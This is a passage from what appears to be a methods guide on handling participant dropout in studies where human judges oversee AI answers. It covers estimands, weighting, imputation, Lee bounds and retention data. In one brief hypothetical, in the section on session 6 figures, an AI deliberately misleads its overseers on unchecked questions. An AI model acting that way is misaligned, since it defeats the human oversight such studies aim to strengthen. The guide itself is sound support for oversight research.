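| Treatment policy | Her final result counts as it stands | How accurate are judges assigned to debate at the end, whether or not they kept attending? |
| Hypothetical | Researchers estimate the result she would have had without stopping | How accurate would the judges be if higher pay had kept them all? |
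| Composite | Stopping is part of the outcome | How many of the questions given to this arm end in a right decision, if a coin decides for absent judges? |
| While on treatment | Only her results before she stopped count | How accurate are judges for as long as they keep judging? |
| Principal stratum | She counts only if she belongs to a group defined by what she would do under each protocol | Which protocol is better for judges who would stay under either? |

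The treatment policy strategy corresponds to intention-to-treat analysis and requires a final result even from judges who stopped. ICH notes that it cannot be used when the result does not exist, as when a patient has died. A judge who quit could still take a test, so the obstacle in oversight studies is practical.

The hypothetical strategy requires researchers to specify the imagined scenario. If a server failure locked judges out, researchers can easily picture the same study without the failure. If a judge left because she could not bear reading long debates, something else would have had to change for her to stay. Higher pay might have kept her. Shorter transcripts might have too, but then the study would be estimating the accuracy of a different oversight protocol. According to ICH, the question of what would have happened if everyone had stayed is poorly defined until researchers discuss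 the conditions under which participants would have stayed.

Under a composite strategy, the result depends on the value researchers give to an absence. If they count every absent judge's decision as wrong, the 100 judges score 45% in session 6, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. This scoring is too harsh unless a missing decision does as much harm as a wrong one.

The **while-on-treatment** strategy can give two answers even with no missing results, depending on how researchers average. Suppose all 40 judges who leave do so after session 1. Counting each judge's own average once gives 70%. Averaging over all decisions, as Rahman and colleagues did, gives nearly 74%, because judges who stayed count six times as much as those who left. ICH recommends that researchers also report how long people continued, because a treatment can look good simply by ending early for the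 people it suits least.

The **principal stratum** strategy comes closest to what researchers usually want from a completers-only analysis, but it covers only the judges who would stay under both protocols. In the example where debate keeps 45 strong and 15 weak judges and consultancy keeps 15 strong and 45 weak ones, at most 15 strong and 15 weak judges in every 100 would stay under both. So at least half of the 60 completers in each arm would have left the other arm. The gap between the protocols is zero for the judges who would stay under both, but 10 points for the completers.

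Researchers cannot identify these judges directly, because each judge works in only one arm. They have to infer who these judges are or calculate bounds on the effect for them, and both require assumptions. ICH warns that a per-protocol analysis does not estimate the effect in any principal stratum, since it may compare different kinds of people across arms.

### How one trial of AI help counted its dropouts

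Few long trials of AI define an estimand in this way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of one that does. It is not an oversight study, because participants did practical tasks themselves instead of judging an AI's answers, but the researchers faced the same problem of keeping people for many sessions.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, 77 to an arm with language models and internet access and 76 to an arm with internet access alone. Before assignment, everyone completed a four-hour introduction to language models. Participants then worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing.

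Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions and formed the per-protocol group, 64 in each arm. The other 25 (13 with language models and 12 without) stopped early or attended too rarely, but the published averages imply that they still attended roughly two-thirds of the sessions.

The main analysis included all 153 participants in their assigned arms. Its outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of tasks, and it used the treatment policy strategy for people who stopped, withdrew or broke the study's rules. No results are missing because anyone who leaves before finishing the tasks counts as a failure. For an outcome of this kind, treatment policy and composite strategies give the same answer.

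For a further analysis of how quickly people succeeded, the researchers used a hypothetical strategy. It uses each person's record up to the day they left and assumes they would then have succeeded at the same rate as similar people who stayed. This is a stronger assumption, and the researchers labelled the analysis exploratory.

They also published the per-protocol results, which differed noticeably from the main analysis for only one task.

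| Analysis of that task | Succeeded with language models | Succeeded with internet only | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 14 points | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 17 points | 0.025 |

The effect is significant in the second row but not the first, although the arm with language models has 11 more successes in both. The per-protocol analysis divides the successes by fewer people, because it leaves out 25 participants, only four of whom had succeeded. The arms lost similar numbers of participants, including two who had succeeded in each, so there is little sign that dropout favoured one arm. The two analyses mostly answer different questions, and Hong and colleagues chose the one in the first row as their main analysis before they knew who was in which arm.

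The per-protocol rule also admitted anyone who succeeded at all five tasks before the end, whatever their attendance, so membership of the group depended partly on the outcome. This flaw probably had a negligible effect here because few people did that well, but it could matter more in an oversight study that released its best judges early.

### Three figures for session 6

An oversight study usually measures accuracy, and a judge's leaving doesn't show how she would have answered. The counting rule that worked well for Hong and colleagues would give the 100 judges the harsh 45% above, so an oversight study has to decide how to handle the missing answers.

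Suppose each of the 100 judges should decide one question in session 6. The 60 who attend are right 75% of the time, so they get 45 questions right. The overall accuracy then depends on what happens to the other 40 questions:

overall accuracy = 45% + 40% × accuracy on the absent judges' questions

| Who decides the absent judges' 40 questions | Accuracy on those questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
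| The judges who stayed | 75% | 75% |
| The absent judges, had they stayed | 62.5% | 70% |
| A coin flip | 50% | 65% |

Each figure is defensible. The 75% applies to the people present, and to the whole workload if they can take on the extra questions without becoming less accurate. The 70% is the hypothetical estimand, and the treatment policy strategy would give the same figure if the 40 came back for a final test. The 65% is a composite estimand for a system in which nobody replaces an absent judge and her questions, each with two possible answers, are answered more or less at random.

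In practice, the alternative to a human decision might be to accept the AI's answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accepting its answers to the 40 unchecked questions gives an overall accuracy of 81%, higher than if all the judges had stayed. If the AI is trying to mislead its overseers on those questions, overall accuracy could fall towards 45%. A composite estimand therefore needs a realistic account of what happens when no judge is available.

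Which figure to use depends on the question. If the question is whether judges learned, only the 70% figure gives the right answer, because it covers the same 100 people as session 1. The 75% and 65% figures would show a 5-point gain and a 5-point loss, even though nobody changed. If the question is how well a particular team will perform, the 75% or 65% figure may be more useful.

The figures span 10 points, about the size of debate's advantage over consultancy in the study by Khan and colleagues. A researcher who chooses what to estimate after seeing the results could find an improvement, a decline or no change in the same data. ICH requires researchers to make this choice before the trial begins and treats later changes as a reason to trust the trial less.

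### The case for measuring only those who stay

A critic might object that most of this effort is misplaced. Companies that employ people to check AI systems will screen applicants, dismiss poor performers and lose staff who dislike the work. The overseers who matter will be the ones who stay, so a study should measure their accuracy.

This is a serious objection, and ICH supports part of it. People stop treatments in ordinary life too, and ICH warns that preventing events that would normally occur in practice can make a trial less representative. A study that kept all 100 judges by paying them very high rates might describe a workforce that no employer will have.

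The objection holds if the same selection would occur in actual use and the analysis includes its cost. Suppose a company runs the same six sessions with the same pay and feedback, then employs the 60 people who finish. Their accuracy will be 75%, so a forecast of 70% would be too low. But the company had to recruit 100 people to get those 60, so if recruiting and training cost 300 dollars a person, each judge who stays costs 500 dollars. If the company instead has 100 posts to fill and replaces the 40 leavers with new recruits, who average 70%, the team's accuracy is 73%.

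The same selection seems unlikely to occur in a workplace. In a study, small bonuses and low scores may drive weak judges away, but an employer cannot base bonuses or scores on accuracy without knowing the right answers. It could test staff on questions with known answers, but the selection would then depend on how closely the test resembles the real work. A rule that does not use the answers, like the one Khan and colleagues applied, seems more likely to carry over.

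Some overseers will also be unable to leave. A hospital that adopts an AI system for reading scans will probably ask its existing doctors to check the results. Doctors who dislike the procedure are more likely to skim than to resign, and a study of completers would not show how accurate they are.

The objection is weakest when a study compares protocols that retain different people. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 840 people to five arms of almost equal size and asked them to rate claims after a briefing. Before the end, 91 people left, 74 of them on the briefing pages. In the two arms whose briefings covered strategies, 25 and 17 people left on those pages (about 15% and 10%), compared with 10 or 11 (about 6%) in each of the other three arms.

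The researchers acknowledge that people who finished the strategy arms may be more patient or motivated than the others. They could not check this using age or other characteristics for most of those who dropped out, because 86 of the 91 had returned the task on the recruitment site Prolific, which hides those details. If patient people judge claims better, part of any advantage in those arms comes from who stayed.

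A more extreme invented case shows why this matters for choosing a protocol. Suppose a tedious protocol makes every judge 3 points less accurate, and 45 of the 50 weak judges and 5 of the 50 strong ones drop out. The 50 who remain average 75%. A simpler protocol leaves accuracy unchanged and keeps all 100 judges, who average 70%. Comparing only the judges who stay favours the tedious protocol by 5 points, although it made every judge less accurate.

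The critic could correctly answer that a company using the tedious protocol would end up with a team that is right 75% of the time. But if the company selected the same 50 people with a short test and gave them the simpler protocol, they would be right 78% of the time.

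## Estimating accuracy when some results are missing

To estimate how accurate all their judges would have been if none had left, researchers can make an assumption about the absent judges and calculate a single figure, or assume less and calculate a range. Whether a method gives the right answer depends mainly on why the judges left.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the loss depends on. Scores are **missing completely at random** if the loss has nothing to do with the scores, recorded or unrecorded. For example, a judge might leave because her employer moves her to another city. If all the losses are of this kind, the judges who remain are a random sample of those who began, so their average score is unbiased.

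Scores are **missing at random** if the loss depends only on things the researchers recorded. The name is misleading, because the loss need not be random in the ordinary sense. Suppose a judge quits after seeing that she scored 55% in session 1, while other judges with the same score stay. If quitting depends only on that score, the judges who stayed would do as well in session 6, on average, as she would have, so researchers can use their scores to estimate hers.

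Scores are **missing not at random** if, among judges with identical records, whether a score is missing depends on the score itself. A judge might score 75% in session 1, start to find the transcripts confusing, and quit before session 4, in which she would have scored 55%. Her record contains only the 75%, and the session 4 scores of judges who also scored 75% but stayed are a poor guide to hers.

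A difference in early scores between participants who left and those who stayed is evidence that the data are not missing completely at random. But no test can distinguish data that are missing at random from data that are missing not at random, because it would need the missing scores. Researchers can make the assumption that data are missing at random more plausible by recording more about each session. If every session ended with a question about how confusing the transcripts were, the earlier answers of the judge who quit in confusion would probably have shown some sign of it.

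### Weighting the judges who stayed

Inverse-probability weighting lets each judge who stayed stand in for similar judges who left. Researchers estimate each judge's chance of staying from what they recorded about the judge, usually with a logistic regression. They then weight each remaining judge by one divided by that chance and take the weighted average of the final scores.

In the example of 100 judges, the strong ones have a 90% chance of staying and the weak ones 30%. Each strong judge who stayed gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each weak one gets 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The 45 strong judges then count as 50 and the 15 weak ones also count as 50, which brings the average accuracy from 75% back to 70%.

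The correction makes the estimate less precise because it gives extra weight to the 15 weak judges who stayed. The weighted average of all 60 judges is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 45. If no weak judges had stayed, the method would have failed because there would have been no one to give the extra weight to.

In practice, researchers do not know which judges are strong. They might have only a session 1 score from 20 questions, which reflects about half skill and half luck. Whether weighting by that score corrects the accuracy estimate depends on why judges dropped out.

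If judges left because of their session 1 score itself, weighting by that score is correct even though it is partly luck. This weighting also solves the problem in the section on learning, where judges differed in skill in one version of the example and only in luck in the other. It gives an accuracy of 70% in session 6 in both versions, so the researchers would correctly find no learning without knowing which version was true.

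The problem is harder if judges left because of their skill, perhaps because weak judges could tell they were struggling whatever their score. Weak judges who were lucky in session 1 and scored 75% are then more likely to leave than strong judges with the same score, so the 75% scorers who remain are better on average than the original group. Weighting by the session 1 score then gives about 72.4%, which removes only about half of the bias. A longer first test would remove more of it.

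A follow-up survey in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* shows how much weighting can matter when few people are missing. For the second experiment, in September 2025, the researchers recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The three arms were a dialogue against the theory, an unrelated chat and a list of facts. About a month later, 872 of the 1,042 believers answered the follow-up survey, including 85.7% of the dialogue arm and 81.6% of the other two arms combined.

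The researchers used each person's beliefs before and after the conversation, age, education, party, belief in God and trust in AI to estimate their chance of returning. The resulting weights ranged only from 1.01 to 2.15, and the 872 people had an effective sample size of 862. Without weights, people from the dialogue arm scored 3.3 points lower on a 100-point scale of general conspiracy beliefs (p = 0.044), and weighting reduced the difference to 2.3 points (p = 0.16).

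The researchers point out that weighting corrects only for characteristics they measured. Their first experiment also had another problem: none of the 27 believers who had quit partway through came back for the follow-up, so no weighting of the people who did return could represent them.

### Filling in the missing scores

Multiple imputation fills in the missing scores several times over, and works as follows:

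1. Among the judges who stayed, the researchers model how session 6 scores depend on what they recorded earlier, such as session 1 scores.
2. They use the model to draw a plausible session 6 score for each absent judge. The draw includes random variation, because two judges with the same record rarely get the same score, and because the model itself is uncertain.
3. They repeat this to make perhaps 20 completed data sets, and analyse each one as if nothing were missing.
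4. They average the 20 estimates. The variance of the result is the average variance within the data sets plus the variance of the estimates between them, multiplied by (1 + 1/20).

Filling in the missing results several times matters because using only one filled-in data set means treating guesses as measurements, which makes the accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. The spread between the data sets shows how much the guesses could vary.

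Weighting requires a good model of who stays, and imputation requires a good model of how judges score. Both assume that the data are missing at random. In the example, imputation gives 70% if the researchers know each judge's skill. If they have only the session 1 score and judges left because of their skill, imputation gives about the same estimate as weighting (72.4%) because both use the same information.

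A mixed-effects model, the kind that Michael and colleagues fitted to their debates, uses every score each judge recorded without filling any in. With only two sessions, its estimate of the session 6 average for all judges comes close to this:

session 6 average of those who stayed − *r* × (session 1 average of those who stayed − session 1 average of everyone)

Here *r* is the correlation between judges' scores in the two sessions, which the model estimates from the judges who attended both. In the skill version of the example, *r* is 1 and the estimate is 75 − 1 × 5 = 70%. In the luck version, *r* is 0 and the estimate is 70 − 0 × 5 = 70%.

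Like weighting, the model gives the right estimate in both versions because staying depended on a recorded score. If staying had depended on skill instead, and the score was half luck, the estimate would be 75 − 0.5 × 5 = 72.5%. The model does better when judges attend several sessions before leaving, because more scores give a better measure of their skill. It also relies on the assumption that absent judges would have improved or tired at the same rate as those who stayed, which is doubtful if slow learners are the ones who quit.

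### Why carrying the last score forward misleads

Carrying the last score forward assumes that a judge's score would have stayed the same in the sessions they missed, but experiments on learning are run because scores may change between sessions.

Suppose practice makes all 100 judges 10 points more accurate by session 6, but 40 of them leave after session 1. If everyone had stayed, average accuracy would have risen from 70% to 80%. The 60 who stay average 85% in session 6. Carrying forward the leavers' session 1 average of 62.5% gives an overall average of 76%, so the estimated gain is 6 points instead of 10.

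Carrying scores forward can also favour one protocol over another. Suppose that debate and consultancy both raise judges' accuracy from 70% to 80%, and that both arms lose judges at random after session 1, but debate loses 10 of 100 and consultancy loses 40 of 100. Carrying scores forward gives 79% for debate and 76% for consultancy, a gap caused entirely by the difference in dropout.

Carrying scores forward can mislead even when nobody learns. In the luck version of the example, most leavers had an unlucky session 1, and the method assumes their bad luck would have lasted. It gives 67% instead of 70%.

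Participants in the conspiracy experiments had a single conversation, so learning over sessions was not a concern. Most of those who quit were in the dialogue arm, and using their initial beliefs as their final ones makes the dialogue look less effective than it was for those who finished it. That is a cautious choice unless some people left after the conversation had strengthened their belief in the theory. In the related experiments in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) excluded people with no final rating, 38 in one study and 26 in the other. They were only about 3% of those who would otherwise have qualified, so the two approaches would probably have given similar results.

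### One invented study, several answers

Suppose researchers assign 100 judges to debate and 100 to consultancy, then ask each judge one final question. In the debate arm 90 judges answer, 72 correctly, and in the consultancy arm 75 answer, 54 correctly. Each arm has 50 judges who did well on a short test before assignment and 50 who did badly.

| | Debate arm | Consultancy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores: correct, of those who answered | 44 of 50 (88%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
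| Lower test scores: correct, of those who answered | 28 of 40 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| All: correct, of those who answered | 72 of 90 (80%) | 54 of 75 (72%) |

The estimated accuracy gap between the two protocols depends on how the researchers treat the 10 judges missing from one arm and the 25 missing from the other.

| Method | Debate | Consultancy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only judges who answered | 80% | 72% | +8 |
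| Weight by test score | 79% | 70% | +9 |
| Impute from test score | 79% | 70% | +9 |
| Absent judges guess | 77% | 66.5% | +10.5 |
| Absent judges are all wrong | 72% | 54% | +18 |
| Worst case for debate | 72% | 79% | −7 |
| Best case for debate | 82% | 54% | +28 |
| Lee bounds, lower | 76% | 72% | +4 |
| Lee bounds, upper | 96% | 72% | +24 |

Of debate's 50 lower-scoring judges, 40 answered and 28 were correct, so weighting counts those 28 correct answers as 35. Adding the 44 from the higher scorers gives 79. Imputation also gives 79, because seven of the ten absent judges would be expected to answer correctly. A mixed model and carrying the last score forward both need several scores under the same protocol for each judge, so neither has a row here. An ordinary regression that includes the test score would also give about 9.

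The rows that count absent judges as guessing or as wrong use composite estimands of the kind described in the previous section, so they do not estimate what those judges would have scored.

The **worst-case bounds** require no assumptions about why judges left. The lower bound on debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy counts all ten judges missing from debate as wrong and all 25 missing from consultancy as right. The upper bound does the reverse. The width of the interval is the sum of the two loss rates, here 10% plus 25%, or 35 points. Recruiting more judges would not narrow it if the loss rates stayed the same.

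The lower bound of −7 is possible but hard to believe. It is more useful to calculate how accurate the absent judges would have to be for debate to have no advantage. If debate's ten absent judges had been right half the time, consultancy's 25 would have needed to be right 92% of the time to close the gap, compared with 72% for the consultancy judges who stayed. Researchers can defend debate's advantage by arguing that 92% is unrealistic, and critics can dispute that.

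None of these figures includes sampling error. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the observed 8-point gap runs from about −5 to +21, so this study would have been too small to establish an advantage for debate even if nobody had dropped out.

### Lee bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed a narrower range that requires one extra assumption. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) explains that his method builds on earlier work by Horowitz and Manski, and that attrition in randomised trials is one of its main uses.

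The assumption, called monotonicity, is that assignment to one arm instead of the other does not cause some people to stay and others to leave. Here it means that every judge who would stay in the consultancy arm would also stay in the debate arm. The 75 judges who answered in the consultancy arm would therefore all have stayed under either protocol. The 90 who answered in the debate arm include about 75 such judges and about 15 who would have left if assigned to consultancy.

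Nobody knows which 15 judges they are, so the method calculates the effect at both extremes. If they all answered correctly, removing them leaves 57 correct out of 75, or 76%, and debate is ahead by 4 points. If they all answered incorrectly, removing them leaves 72 out of 75, or 96%, and debate is ahead by 24 points. The true effect for judges who would stay under either protocol is between these two estimates.

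The bounds apply only to judges who would stay under all of the protocols. They correspond to the principal stratum estimand from the previous section, so a company could not use them to estimate how its whole workforce would perform.

The bounds exclude zero, but this is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the lower bound is itself an estimate. With 100 judges in each arm, its 95% interval is roughly −11 to +19. At the same rates, each arm would need more than 1,300 judges for that interval to exclude zero.

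More questions per judge would narrow the Lee bounds considerably. With one question, a judge scores either 0% or 100%, so trimming 15 judges can move the average a lot. If each judge instead answered 20 questions, and scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 points, trimming the same share of judges would move debate's average by only about 4 points in either direction. The Lee bounds would then be about +4 to +12.

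### When the assumption fails

In the example from the section on differential attrition, debate keeps mostly strong judges and consultancy keeps mostly weak ones. This violates monotonicity because some judges would stay only under debate and others only under consultancy. Both arms keep 60 judges, so the method trims nobody, and the upper and lower bounds are both +10. A researcher who relied on these bounds would report a false 10-point effect with no uncertainty from dropout.

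This could happen in an oversight study whenever the two protocols are unpleasant in different ways. The assumption is easier to defend when the arms differ only in that one requires more of participants, such as an extra hour of training.

*Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) notes that trimming bounds work whether the treatment makes results more or less likely to be missing, as long as the direction is the same for everyone. Its reanalysis of an existing experiment found signs that the direction was not the same for everyone. Both this paper and *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) discuss one remedy, which is to apply the method separately to people with similar recorded characteristics so that the direction can differ between groups.

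In the example with strong and weak judges, trimming each group separately gives the correct estimate if the researchers know which judges are strong. They trim strong judges from the debate arm, which keeps more of them, and weak judges from the consultancy arm, which keeps more of those. Every strong judge is right 80% of the time and every weak judge 60%, so trimming doesn't change average accuracy within either group, and the estimated effect is zero in both.

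With real judges, a short test before assignment would identify the groups only roughly. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* also objects that the assumption must hold for every person, even among those with the same recorded characteristics. Two judges with the same test score can dislike different protocols. Researchers can at least check whether the same arm keeps more judges in every group. If the direction differs between groups, the ordinary bounds are wrong. The assumption may still fail for some individuals even when the direction is the same in every group.

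### Three studies from 2026

Three recent studies with people and AI reported Lee bounds after their arms lost different shares of participants. None was a multi-week oversight study. The misinformation briefing experiment took place in a single session, as did the conspiracy experiments apart from their follow-up surveys, and the workplace experiment had two tasks on the same day. Their loss rates are therefore a poor guide to how many participants a six-session study would lose, but the bounds would be calculated the same way.

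The table gives the share of people with a result in the treated arm and in the comparison arm. In the conspiracy experiments, a negative difference means the dialogue reduced belief.

| Comparison | Share with a result | Observed difference | Lee bounds | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full briefing against no briefing | 86% and 92% | +0.23 | +0.05 to +0.43 | −0.28 to +0.76 |
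| Full briefing against a short reminder | 86% and 92% | +0.32 | +0.12 to +0.50 | −0.20 to +0.82 |
| Conspiracy dialogue against unrelated chat, first experiment | 90% and 98% | −9.1 | −12.0 to −7.5 | −16.6 to −2.8 |
| Conspiracy dialogue against list of facts, first experiment | 90% and 100% | −4.6 | −9.0 to −1.8 | −13.9 to +3.5 |
| Conspiracy dialogue against unrelated chat, second experiment | 97.2% and 96.5% | −8.0 | −8.2 to −7.4 | −11.7 to −3.8 |
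| Workplace protocol, task A | 73% and 96% | −5.0 | −7.0 to −3.3 | −8.7 to −1.6 |
| Workplace training, task B | 45% and 63% | +0.8 | −1.6 to +1.9 | includes zero |

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* taught some participants the persuasion strategies that false claims tend to use, then asked everyone to rate how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The main outcome was how much higher a person rated true claims than false ones. Completion was 83% and 86% in the two arms that taught the strategies, and 92% to 93% in the other three.

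To calculate the bounds, the researchers removed ten of the 155 people who finished in each comparison arm. They assumed that a briefing can only discourage people from finishing. This is plausible because the strategy briefings were long and most people who quit did so on the briefing pages. A few people might have stayed because they found the briefing interesting, but probably not many.

The bounds are all above zero, so if the assumption holds, dropout alone did not create the apparent benefit. The benefit could still be due to chance, because the original estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers could not use age or education to narrow the bounds because they lacked this information for nearly everyone who quit.

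The dropout counts given earlier for the conspiracy dialogues (32, three and none) come from the first experiment. In the second, 28 people quit the dialogue, 12 quit the unrelated chat and three quit the list of facts. The researchers calculated Lee bounds for people who believed a conspiracy theory, and the bounds excluded zero for every effect that was significant in the main analysis. When the researchers also allowed for chance, the range still excluded zero for all the significant effects in the second experiment, but in the first it included zero for the two significant effects measured against the list of facts.

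In the first experiment, the dialogue arm kept fewer believers than the unrelated chat. In the second, it kept 0.7 percentage points more, so the researchers trimmed the dialogue arm instead. That difference could easily be chance. But if arguing with an AI drives some people away and holds the attention of others, the assumption that the dialogue affects dropout in only one direction fails in both experiments. This could hardly matter in the second, because so few people quit.

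The largest losses are in a field experiment by Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, in which 388 employees of the retailer Gap worked in 194 pairs. For task A, each pair had 30 minutes to write a plan for using AI in their department. Half the pairs had to follow a protocol in which they met online, talked the plan through, and had Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot draft it from a transcript. The others could use Copilot however they liked.

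Of the 97 pairs in each arm, 26 with the protocol (27%) and four without it (4%) produced no document. Partners in some pairs with the protocol could not connect with each other. An AI grader scored the documents out of 22, and pairs with the protocol scored 5 points lower on average. The researchers call this an intention-to-treat comparison, but it covers only pairs that produced a document.

Farach and colleagues trimmed 24% of the documents from the arm without the protocol and got bounds of −7.0 to −3.3. Monotonicity is plausible here because the extra steps seem unlikely to help a pair finish in time. Without that assumption, and given a lowest possible score of 2, the worst-case bounds for all 97 pairs in each arm are about −7.5 to −1.4, which are still entirely negative.

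Other problems therefore give more reason to doubt this result than the missing documents do. Everyone in the protocol arm worked in the afternoon and everyone else in the morning, and the AI grader tended to give longer documents higher scores. The researchers argue that afternoon tiredness typically has a much smaller effect than the one they found, but the two sessions could also have differed in other ways.

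For task B, each employee was asked to write a response to concerns about AI, after training that presented Copilot either as a thought partner or as an ordinary tool. In the thought-partner arm, 55% submitted nothing, compared with 37% in the other arm. Average scores hardly differed, and the bounds of −1.6 to +1.9 are consistent with a modest effect in either direction. The thought-partner training appeared to help only when the researchers counted perfect scores. Among submitted responses, 77% in the thought-partner arm were perfect, compared with 62% in the other arm. The Lee bounds for that 15-point gap run from −10 to +31 points.

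Monotonicity is also harder to defend for task B, where the researchers are less sure why the loss was uneven. The same people had just done task A with the more demanding protocol, which may have made some of them give up, while the new training may have encouraged others to finish. If so, even the wide range of −10 to +31 might not contain the true effect.

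## Keeping judges: spare recruits, trial sessions, pay and follow-up

Bounds as wide as −10 to +31 come mostly from the number of missing results, so the most direct way to narrow them is to keep more judges. Researchers can also plan for the losses they cannot prevent.

### How many judges to recruit

The basic formula for overrecruitment is:

recruits needed = judges needed at the end / expected share who stay

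Over several sessions, the share who stay is the product of the return rates from each session to the next. If the same share returns every time, the formula becomes:

recruits needed = judges needed at the end / (return rate)^(number of sessions − 1)

Suppose researchers need 40 judges in session 6 and expect 93% to return each time. After five returns, about 70% (0.93⁵) would remain, so they need 58 recruits. With a return rate of 90%, they would need 68.

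A study that recruits 58 judges keeps 40 on average, but if judges leave independently of one another, it has about a 40% chance of ending with fewer. Recruiting 64 cuts that chance to about 10%.

Researchers usually guess the return rate. *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies* (Jones, 2026), a guide for Prolific users, suggests a pilot with 50 to 100 people over two or three sessions. But if 47 of 50 pilot judges return, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%, so the main study could need as many as 96 recruits or as few as 45.

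Asking people whether they will come back is a worse guide. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-part survey on Mechanical Turk. In the first part, 96% of participants said they intended to complete the second, but only 42% did so about six weeks later.

Extra recruits make the estimate more precise but do not remove bias. If the study in the main example recruits 1,000 judges instead of 100, session 6 has 450 strong judges and 150 weak ones, who still average 75%. With 20 questions per judge, the 95% confidence interval narrows from about 72–78% to about 74–76%.

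### Replacing judges midway

A study that loses judges faster than expected can recruit more. Jones describes a study that planned for 80% retention and is seeing 60%. If it needs 40 people at the end, it has to recruit 67 instead of 50, so it opens 17 more places in the first session.

Recruiting more judges restores the sample size, but the new recruits are subject to the same selective dropout as the old ones. In the main example, researchers would need about 167 recruits for 100 to finish all six sessions, and those 100 would average 75%.

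Replacing people who drop out can also hide attrition. In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) gave each of four groups 40 places on Prolific, which offered the place of anyone who withdrew to someone new. All four groups ended with 40 people who had finished the experimental tasks, but 64 people had entered one group and 51 another. The researchers reported both the entry and completion counts. The completion counts alone would have made the groups look equally stable.

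Refilling places within an arm also weakens random assignment, because late recruits end up more often in the arm that loses more people. If late recruits differ from early ones, the arms will differ too. It is safer to recruit replacements in batches and randomly assign each batch across all arms, though the arms may finish with unequal numbers.

### What retention to expect

The studies below did not test oversight protocols, but they had to bring people back repeatedly, often to work with AI.

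In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with the 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. A year later, 114 of them answered a survey for 20 dollars, which was generous pay because most needed about 19 minutes. Retention was 75% in one of the original arms and 78% in the other.

The 35 who did not return were younger and more impulsive, and 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. If impulsive judges decide hastily, a similar loss in an oversight study would raise its measured accuracy. The starting count of 149 excludes anyone who quit during the five weeks, so retention from the beginning was probably lower.

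*Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* reports almost the same rate, with 254 of 331 people (77%) answering a second survey on vaccination after about a year. Only 262 were still active on Prolific, and 97% of those took part, so the study lost people mainly because researchers could no longer reach them. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan review of attrition research, treats losing contact as a separate problem and recommends contacting people between sessions just to keep their details up to date. Asking student judges for a second email address might be enough, since their university addresses may expire when they graduate.

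Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, 2025) ran a trial in which they asked Central Bank of Ireland staff to answer questions about documents or data with or without an AI tool. They lost about a quarter of participants, which they attributed to holidays, other work and being unable to pay people for finishing.

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, the study of AI for behaviour change, asked people to exercise to exhaustion every day for 28 days and upload a video. Some saw AI-generated videos of a fitter version of themselves. The number of active participants fell from 31 to 15, although on average about 97% of those active continued from one day to the next.

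The two arms lost people at similar rates, but those who finished in the control arm had started out significantly more interested in the exercises than those who dropped out. The researchers found no such difference in the arm with AI videos. They argue that a highly motivated control arm is harder to beat, which makes their result conservative. That is reasonable, but the study was too small to rule out a similar difference in the AI-video arm.

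The largest experiment is *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, which followed 1,798 people on Prolific over five sessions. 80% completed all five when the sessions were a week apart, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart. The longer gaps also extended the study from four weeks to 16, so the results don't show whether people left because of the gaps or the longer commitment.

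| Study | Schedule | Pay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | One survey a year after a five-week study | $20 | 77% |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Two tasks at work | Nothing for finishing | About 75% |
| *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* | Daily exercise for 28 days | $20 for each full week | 48% |
| *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* | Five weekly sessions | £6 or £9 an hour, some with a bonus | 80% |
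| The same experiment | Five sessions, four weeks apart | The same | 50% |
| Hong and colleagues | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Hourly pay and a bonus for finishing | 84% attended at least 35 |

Jones mentions better results on Prolific, including 90% retention over 30 daily sessions, but Prolific, which sells the service, picked these successes.

If the rates in the large experiment carried over to a sixth session, a study with weekly sessions would need 53 recruits to finish with 40, and one with sessions every four weeks would need 96. Unless a study is about how well judges keep a skill over months, it makes sense to hold the sessions close together.

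### Trial sessions before assignment

A run-in is one or more trial sessions held before random assignment. People who would drop out early do so before they are assigned to an arm, so their departure cannot unbalance the comparison.

A run-in session works best if most losses come early. Suppose 80% of judges return after the first session and 96.5% return after each later one. About 70% still reach session 6, and the study still needs 58 recruits, but about 12 of the 18 expected losses come between the first and second sessions. If the researchers use the first session as the run-in and assign judges when they return, only about six losses can unbalance the arms. In the experiment by Ritchey and colleagues, 65 of the 73 dropouts left during the first of two parts, though people who had finished that part also had unpaid earnings to lose by leaving.

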